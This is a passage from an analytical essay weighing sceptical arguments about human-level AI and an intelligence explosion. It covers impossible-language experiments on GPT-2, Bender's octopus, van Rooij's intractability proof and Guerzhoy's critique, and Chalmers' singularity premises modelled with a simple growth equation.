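The claim is made more confidently than the evidence about people warrants. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that a well-known 1993 study by Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli examined only one person, and that most of the theoretical claims lack systematic tests. Brain scans offer some support, since people seem to use different regions for real grammatical rules and invented counting rules.

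Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim about machines. They altered English text to create artificial languages and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on each. In some languages, they shuffled the words of every sentence, at random or by a fixed rule. In others, they reversed all or part of the sentence. In the subtlest, they put the marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

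Their main measure was perplexity, which is the average penalty from training converted into a number of choices. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better. They trained five copies of the model for each language, and unaltered English was always easiest. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles of whole sentences. Reversed text was much closer to English in difficulty, and the late marker made very little difference.

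Kallini and colleagues therefore looked at the marker more closely. They measured its surprisal, the penalty for that one marker in bits (a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits). Surprisal was lower for a marker right after the verb than for one four words later. But the models did learn the late marker, and they developed much the same internal steps as the model trained on normal text, only more slowly. The experiment counts against the claim that models learn both kinds of language equally well, but it supports the weaker claim that they can learn rules no human language uses.

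The experiment may not have tested Chomsky's distinction properly, though. Tim Hunter objected in a 2025 reply that it never compared a counting rule with a rule about phrases. In the normal version the marker directly follows the verb, so a model could place it by counting zero words after the verb. A fairer test would compare the late marker with one that comes equally late but always at the end of a phrase.

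Results for other languages were less consistent. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), found that GPT-2 tended to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but some impossible languages were easier than some real ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that the altered Italian in Yang's study had a lower perplexity than real Italian.

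In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) then tried six alterations on each of nine languages. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, almost exactly what chance would give, but the results varied widely by alteration. The real version was easier for eight of the nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but for only two when it reversed whole sentences. Ziv and colleagues also split text into words differently from Kallini's team and used other training settings, and they acknowledge that such choices could have changed the results.

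A small experiment in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supports Kallini's side. GPT-2's average penalty was 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. But each condition had only one training run, and the gap is so much larger than in the other studies that some detail of the set-up may have caused it.

All of these experiments used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching normal text.

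| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every second word first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Most of these gaps should shrink, for a mathematical reason. If a fixed, reversible rule scrambles every sentence, each scrambled sentence is exactly as probable as the original, so an ideal predictor that knew the rule would have the same perplexity on both. The gap therefore measures how much worse a particular network predicts the scrambled version, and it should be smaller for a better network. Every learner will do worse on a random shuffle, however, because a random order can't be predicted.

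So Chomsky may have been wrong about GPT-2 and closer to right about its successors. Jia and colleagues think their results fit his claim better than the earlier work did. But their large models had already learned normal English before they saw scrambled English, and may have learned to unscramble it. Size also mattered less within the Qwen2.5 family than the table suggests. The gap on the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 billion parameters to 7 billion, then fell to 17% at 14 billion. Nobody has yet trained a large model on an impossible language from scratch, which would be the fairest test.

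The result of that test will matter more to linguists than to forecasters. A language model that learns patterns no child could learn is a poor model of how children learn language, but it is no less capable for that. Biologists already train language models on protein sequences, whose patterns are very different from those of human language.

### The octopus

Bender's argument does not depend on which grammars a model can learn. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to recover that intention. They illustrate the difference with a story:

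1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A brilliant octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to hang together.
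4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O cannot connect "coconut" or "rope" with anything, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar exchanges. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means and cannot help.

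Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it processes. They compare such a system to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary whose definitions are all in Chinese.

The story supports two claims, one more strongly than the other. The first, that O does not understand, follows almost directly from their definition, since the cable carries only form. The second, that O will fail in an emergency, is a prediction and needs a further argument. They say that O could keep up the pretence only by memorizing infinitely many replies, because people constantly have new things to say. But a good predictor does not have to memorize replies. Coconuts are heavy, they fall and they crack on rocks, and these regularities partly explain the patterns in sentences about them. A system that picks up enough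 such patterns can answer questions nobody has asked before. GPT-2 answered the bear question with a useless threat, but any leading chatbot can now suggest what to do with the sticks.

Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from photographs, from reading tests with answers, or even from programs with examples of correct output. Current models train on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, so the original argument no longer covers them. Bender could answer that none of this resembles how children learn words, which depends on sharing attention with another person. Her paper with Koller mentions Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German from it. This is good evidence about children, but machines that learn differently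 might still become competent.

One passage in the paper weakens any prediction of failure. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. They accept that last possibility, which saves their argument. But if translation does not require understanding, the same may be true of other work that seems to require it.

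### What the parrot was

"Stochastic" means involving chance. The 2021 paper that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others used "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", was mostly about harms. It discussed the energy that training uses, the prejudices in text from the internet, and readers who assume that fluent text must have a mind behind it.

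Taken literally, the description best fits an older kind of program, the Markov model, which chooses the next word by checking what usually followed the last few. Such a program soon runs out of data, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, and even a training set of 10 trillion words contains only a tiny fraction of them. A large language model constantly receives sequences that were not in its training data, so it has to generalize.

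Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use the term "String Statistics Strawman" for the mistake of dismissing language models because they learn statistically from text, as Markov models did. It is not clear that Bender ever made this mistake. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds that the argument in her 2021 paper went well beyond Markov models, and a reader's comment on the essay disputes that the paper equated language models with Markov models.

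The essay also separates several claims that people now make with the phrase. Some mean that a model's competence is brittle and breaks down on unfamiliar problems, or that the model cannot really update its beliefs. Others mean that it lacks genuine goals, or some ingredient that no computation could supply. Researchers can look for brittleness because it would show up in a model's work. A missing ingredient might never affect what the model does, in which case it could not stop an intelligence explosion.

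### Linguists who disagree

Steven Piantadosi, who studies language and cognition at Berkeley, claimed in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's whole approach to language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi, rejected this claim. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who were on Kallini's team, then took a milder position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They think that models can help linguists answer old questions about grammar and learning. In their reply to critics, a dialogue between a theorist named Norm and a computational scientist named Claudette, they add that nobody should treat the models of 2026 as the best this research will ever produce.

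The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge the models by how well they fit one theory of grammar. He notes that young children use language skilfully long before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical. Models trained only to predict text show a similar gap, since they give grammatical sentences higher probabilities but seem unable to judge grammar when asked. He suggests that this gap shouldn't disqualify models, since it doesn't disqualify children.

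Even if models have mastered language, they may not be intelligent in other ways. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2024 that knowing the rules of a language and using it to think are separate abilities. The strongest evidence comes from people with severe aphasia. Some have lost nearly all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic and play chess. If people can think without language, a model might be able to produce fluent language without much thought. That is a good reason to test models directly on mathematics, programming and planning rather than infer intelligence from polished prose.

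### "The evidence is clear"

Four academics at the University of California San Diego looked at that wider evidence and concluded that AI already has human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) wrote, "The evidence is clear". Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Bergen is a linguist.

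The four start from roughly the usual definition of AGI. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers. A system reaches the lowest by holding an ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level work in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The four think current models have reached the first two tiers, and that nobody should demand the third, since very few people would meet it.

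They also reject several common requirements for intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote them arguing that a system can be intelligent without a body, as an alien that communicated only by radio would be, and without goals of its own, as an oracle would be if it answered every question correctly but never spoke first. In further excerpts, which appear in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they accuse sceptics of "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements".

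But Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and they set aside the view that nobody has it as too far from most discussion of AI. Gopnik's view is close to the one they set aside, so they do not answer her. They also do not claim that machines have surpassed people.

The replies attacked the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous table of good answers to everything anyone could type. It would pass any written test, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. The example is convincing as a point about definitions but less so as an objection to real systems, because a table that covered every 100-word message would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine has to work out its answers somehow. Maudlin replied to another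 reader that language models prove only that an unintelligent system can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

Alfredo Vannacci makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas we already know that language models work by statistical prediction. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. That standard is too strict, since the behaviour of any computer program follows from its mechanism. Explaining every transistor in a calculator does not show that the calculator cannot add. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises functionalism, the theory that a mind is whatever does the things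 that minds do. Philosophers have argued over that theory for decades, and better test results will not settle the dispute.

The reply that matters most for forecasts is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, because much of it concerns performance. They say that current systems are brittle, sensitive to the wording of a request and poor at long chains of reasoning. In one experiment they describe, models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

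They also play down the open mathematical problems that models had solved by then, describing them as isolated cases solved by a very fast search through known techniques. OpenAI's October release of 722 papers makes "isolated" hard to defend, though many of the proofs may also combine known methods, as human mathematicians often do. The finding about overconfidence holds up better, and overconfidence would be a serious weakness in a researcher.

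### Research without understanding

Forecasters can concede nearly everything the linguists say about meaning. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs better machines, so an intelligence explosion could begin even if that machine understands nothing in Bender's sense. The linguists' argument counts against the forecast only if lack of understanding makes machines worse at research.

For that to happen, research would have to depend on some ability that machines cannot get without understanding, and that neither more training nor better tools could replace. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull suggested a plausible candidate when they wrote about explanation. A scientist planning an experiment has to work out what she would see if her idea were wrong. Chen and colleagues use almost the same ability as their test, since they think a system has a model of the world if it can predict what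 would happen in different circumstances. The two sides therefore disagree about whether machines have this ability, and researchers can check by asking a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments.

Learning from few examples is another candidate. The 2023 essay praised the human mind for working with "small amounts of information", whereas a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, where the rules stay the same and a machine can play as many games as it needs. But researchers often face questions on which only a handful of results exist, and a slow learner may not get enough examples to catch up.

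How much a lack of insight matters also depends on how quickly a laboratory can test ideas. Suppose a model proposes 100 changes to a training method but cannot predict which five would help. If each trial takes an hour, the laboratory can run all 100 in about four days and keep the five that work. If each trial takes a month and ties up most of the laboratory's chips, all 100 would take more than eight years, and a person who could pick out the ten most promising would be more valuable than the model that proposed them.

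## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

Experiments can show whether machines lack a particular ability that research requires. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues claim to have settled a broader question with mathematics. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they write that they "formally prove" that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Van Rooij and Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and some of their co-authors specialize in the theory of computation.

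They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they argue that no method of training on data could find one in a realistic amount of time.

### Intractable problems

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*³. If no such method exists, the problem is intractable, and the time needed soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. Suppose a lock has *n* on-off switches, only one setting opens it, and a machine can try a billion settings a second. The last column shows how long the same machine would take to solve a problem that needs *n*³ steps.

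| Switches | Possible settings | Time to try them all | Time for *n*³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 1 second | 0.00003 seconds |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 0.0002 seconds |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | 0.001 seconds |

Many hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where a solver may have to try many possibilities but anyone can check a finished grid. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable answers NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything in NP. Most experts believe no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues depends on this assumption, but so does much of modern cryptography, so questioning it would be a weak objection to their argument.

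### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains an AI under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has a computer with room for a program of length *K*, and can draw examples that each pair a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

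Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*(*s*) is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The program has to beat that chance by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

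This is a very low bar. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low because, if even this task is intractable, building a convincing human-like AI from messy real data must be harder.

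### How the proof works

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver can draw samples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program gets every label right, or no program of the permitted length is right more often than

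1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)),

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* = 100 and δ = 0.5, that limit is about 50.1%. The solver has to say which is true. Perfection and coin-tossing sound easy to tell apart, but the perfect program may be hidden among an enormous number of candidates.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.
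2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and give the samples to that method.
3. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats coin-tossing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible under the standard assumptions. So the fast method in step 1 can't exist.

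Step 4 works because the method would have to find a program that beats chance whenever a perfect one exists, and in the other case no program beats chance.

### From the theorem to a forecast

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are therefore false. In their view, nobody can claim that a search is bound to succeed without having a tractable way to carry it out.

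That argument works against anyone who says AGI is certain, but most forecasters give probabilities. A person can reasonably expect a search to succeed even without a method that always works. For example, delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the best route is NP-hard.

The theorem also doesn't show when human-level AI might arrive. It describes how the computation needed grows as situations become longer without limit, but not how much is needed at the length that matters for human-level AI. A method that takes 2^*n* steps is useless at *n* = 100, while one that takes 2^(*n*/1,000) steps is also exponential but needs only about a thousand steps at *n* = 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to know which kind of growth applies to get from "intractable" to "not for decades".

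Van Rooij and colleagues think current AI looks successful because the tests are lenient, and they tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". This is often good advice, since careful experiments have found differences from people, such as the models' overconfidence when evidence is thin. But the group also says that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's own low standard, which is much harder to believe. Suppose a sentence breaks off, and 10 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 would continue it naturally. Random choice finds one of them 0.02% of the time, so a language model that does so half the time beats chance by a factor of 2,500. Finite tests can neither refute a claim about situations of unlimited length nor establish that today's systems fail in that sense.

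### Any behaviour, or human behaviour?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He argues that the proof changes the source of its examples halfway through. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but those in step 2 come from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour quickly could fail on those cases, and then there would be no contradiction.

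The appendix to the original paper requires a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can succeed with that requirement, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody expects a learner to predict the output from examples. Human behaviour has far more structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people seldom utter random strings of letters.

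Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy every condition on a list. SAT is hard in general, but a fast method exists for lists in which no condition involves more than two of the values, so anyone who wants to show that a particular list is hard has to examine that list. Van Rooij and colleagues would likewise have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

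The same gap undermines their claim that the result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Error-free data makes Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's. But the proof also requires the method to work on every pattern, which no real engineer needs, so the real task could be easier overall.

This objection defeats the claimed proof that human-level AI is intractable, but it doesn't show that such AI is feasible. Guerzhoy states that nobody has proved human behaviour to be learnable either.

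### Learning that does happen

Guerzhoy also points out that the argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, every step of the proof stays the same. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to label those photographs well. The substitution even works for the trivial task of sorting pictures into bright and dark. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that labelling photographs falls far short of human vision, and Guerzhoy agrees that image recognition in general is unsolved. But their proof doesn't use any feature of human behaviour that would explain why it is harder to learn than photograph labels.

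The 2012 network succeeded partly because its design suited photographs. It checked every part of an image for the same small patterns, so it didn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place. Researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias. No bias helps with every problem, but a good one can make a particular problem much easier. Nobody knows whether some bias would make human-level cognition learnable, and a proof that learning it is intractable would have to show that none would.

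Experience with other hard problems also suggests caution about drawing conclusions from worst cases. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected from a fast method for solving NP problems, while codes remain unbreakable. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, he attributes part of the power of machine learning models to their use of probabilities, much as a weather forecaster who can't work out whether it will rain can still usefully give a 30% chance.

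The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims, too dismissively, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mostly concern deterministic methods that solve every case. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem covers methods that use randomness. Cryptographers also choose problems that seem hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, so even a superintelligent machine probably could not break a well-designed code by computation alone.

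### Attempts to close the gap

Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and her colleagues emphasise their proof's requirement that the examples come from a source an efficient program could imitate. This excludes some patterns, but it still allows hash functions and streams of gibberish, so it doesn't limit the theorem to anything like human behaviour.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, an earlier paper from the same research group, offers a more promising answer. If famous competitors usually win, "bet on the famous one" is an excellent rule, but the fact that it works doesn't help anyone discover it. Structure in human behaviour might likewise guarantee that a good program exists without making it easy to find. So structure alone doesn't settle the matter, but a proof of intractability has to establish how hard the search is, and this argument leaves that open.

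Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones designed to be unpredictable. If someone encrypted messages with a secret random key, no learner could predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy objects that this is true but uninteresting, because another person couldn't predict them either, and we wouldn't consider that person less than human as a result.

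Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. In an article on psychology and AI that year, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems "decoys" and say that they "cannot scale". They repeat their conclusion without repairing the step that Guerzhoy disputes.

Guerzhoy (2026) has since pointed out, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, that a physical process on Earth did produce creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either the usual assumption about NP is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks no feasible process could create such minds. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.

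*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, a 2020 paper by van Rooij, Patricia Rich and two colleagues, also offers a partial answer. It proves that evolution's own task is intractable on three leading accounts of how minds cope with limited resources. But evolution did produce minds, so the paper's formal task is probably harder than the one evolution faced, because evolution had to succeed only in some lineages and in the environments that actually occurred.

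Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing on different grounds that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. They also argue that the world is "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that averages over the past are an unreliable guide to the future. But people manage in the same world without an accurate model of it, so it is unclear why a machine would need one.

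### Imitating people and surpassing them

Even a sound proof that AI cannot learn human-like behaviour from data would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition, but their formula tests only whether behaviour is human-like. A person asked to multiply two 20-digit numbers in ten seconds would refuse or give a wrong answer, so a machine that gave the right answer would fail the test. Similarly, a machine could be poor at imitating engineers' habits and mistakes but still design better AI systems than they do.

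Learning to design models also doesn't require examples of what people would do, just as AlphaZero didn't need grandmasters' games to learn chess. A laboratory can reward an AI system whenever a change it proposes makes a model faster or more accurate. Such training may prove too slow or too expensive, but it is a different task from Dr. Ingenia's.

Van Rooij and Guest also warn that cognitive science cannot be automated, according to Radboud University. It quotes Guest as saying that a field that let AI take over would risk getting stuck in existing theories. If AI systems also got stuck in existing theories when they worked on AI, recursive self-improvement could slow or stop. Guest also fears that future scientists would lose their skills, which is a reason not to hand over the work but isn't evidence that AI would do it badly.

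Good's argument requires only that each machine find a better design than the last, for as long as the improvements remain large enough. It does not require finding the best possible design, which may well be intractable. Similarly, route planners can find a shorter way to visit 10,000 addresses than the one they used yesterday, even if they never find the shortest one.

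## Would smarter machines keep making smarter machines?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's argument into three premises, which makes it easier to see which part each sceptic rejects:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Extension: soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI that surpasses the cleverest person by at least as much as that person surpasses a mouse.

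Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", his term for anything that stops people or machines from using abilities they have, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. He thought a lack of will was the most likely of these to prevent a singularity. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, so someone could accept the whole argument and still find the timeline in *AI 2027* absurd.

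### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution. An unguided process produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too, and faster. He admits that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too long and complicated to repeat. Chomsky's "eons" and van Rooij's claimed proof are objections to this premise, but Bender's complaint that machines don't understand language isn't, because Chalmers measures intelligence only by what a system does.

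The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible. Simulating a brain may not be either, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. But training a neural network is extendible, because engineers can add data or chips, or improve the algorithm. To reject the premise, a sceptic has to argue that human intelligence is close to a ceiling, or that people happen to be unable to build minds smarter than their own. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players without stalling, so a ceiling at the human level would need explanation.

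François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, attacked the second and third premises in a 2017 essay. The Lifeboat Foundation reproduces its opening under the title *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky responded that year with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Both the reply and Mind Matters (2018) give the essay's title with "impossibility" instead of "implausibility", a much stronger claim than the essay's arguments could establish.

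Chollet observed that of the billions of people who have lived, none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. He expected civilization to do so eventually, through countless people sharing books, computers and mathematics. But he argued that a machine slightly smarter than one person would be no better able than that person to build an even smarter one.

This evidence is weaker than the "billions" make it look, since nearly all of those people lived before computers and very few of the rest tried. A laboratory could also run thousands of copies of a machine and give them the papers and software that human engineers use, so the relevant comparison is between a workforce of machines and a workforce of people.

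Yudkowsky answered with the example of Go. No person working alone could have rediscovered centuries of Go strategy and then beaten the masters, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so in 2017 after three days of playing against itself. A single system can therefore surpass what a civilization has worked out, at least in some fields. Yudkowsky asked why designing AI would be different. One plausible answer is that a Go program can find out who won a practice game almost instantly and with very little computation, whereas a machine that designs a successor has to build and test it.

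Chollet also argued that if people's brains determined how well they solve problems, those with exceptional IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar, and that Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet people have walked on the Moon. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the best human as a limit, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to build something smarter.

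### A model of the third premise

Chalmers bases the third premise on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns, which can keep the total gain below a fixed limit, perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis.

A simple equation shows how much depends on this:

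dI/dt = kI^r.

Here I is the machines' level of whatever ability goes into building better machines, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent r describes how strongly each gain feeds back into further progress. When I doubles, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, exactly 2 if r is 1, and about 2.8 if r is 1.5. If I starts at 1, the solution is

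I = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r)),

except when r is exactly 1, where it is e^(kt). With k = 0.5 a year, the three values of r give these results:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With r at 0.5, the machines improve forever, but each doubling of their capability takes longer than the last. With r at 1, their capability doubles every 1.4 years. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop applying at some point, perhaps because energy or chips run out, but the machines could still improve a lot before then.

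After one year the three columns are hard to tell apart, so a year of measurements would do little to settle the dispute.

The value of r depends on how quickly good ideas run out, how much better a cleverer designer's ideas are, and what else the work requires. Someone has to measure these facts about research, because they don't follow from logic or from any definition of intelligence. They can also change, so r could be 1.5 for two years and 0.5 afterwards. The value of r also means little without a sensible unit for I, because a change of scale can turn steady growth into exponential growth. Chalmers concedes that his argument will fail on some scales.

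### Do good ideas run out?

Chollet thought science was the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. He judged that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, and concluded that scientific progress is linear, which means r is 0 in the equation. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy also has many feedback loops and has grown exponentially. He largely agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed badly run institutions. Neither piece of evidence is very good, since progress in physics has no agreed unit and the world economy grew partly because there were more people.

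David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Unlike Pinker, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and most forecasters envision faster growth.

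Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was that Alan Turing had only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that Turing's advantage was small. These are strong objections, because a single early success cannot show that r stays high for a hundred generations.

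Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about 18-fold. He argues that machines would face the same difficulty, since the easy discoveries would be gone no matter who did the research.

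But Moore's law also shows how a forecaster can accept all this and still expect an explosion. Over those 43 years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed to sustain that growth rose only 18-fold as ideas got harder to find. If the chips had done the research, the supply of researchers could have grown by far more than 18-fold. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but an AI laboratory that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This shows that r can exceed 1 even when ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't prove that r is above 1 for AI, because software improvements may run out much sooner than chip improvements did.

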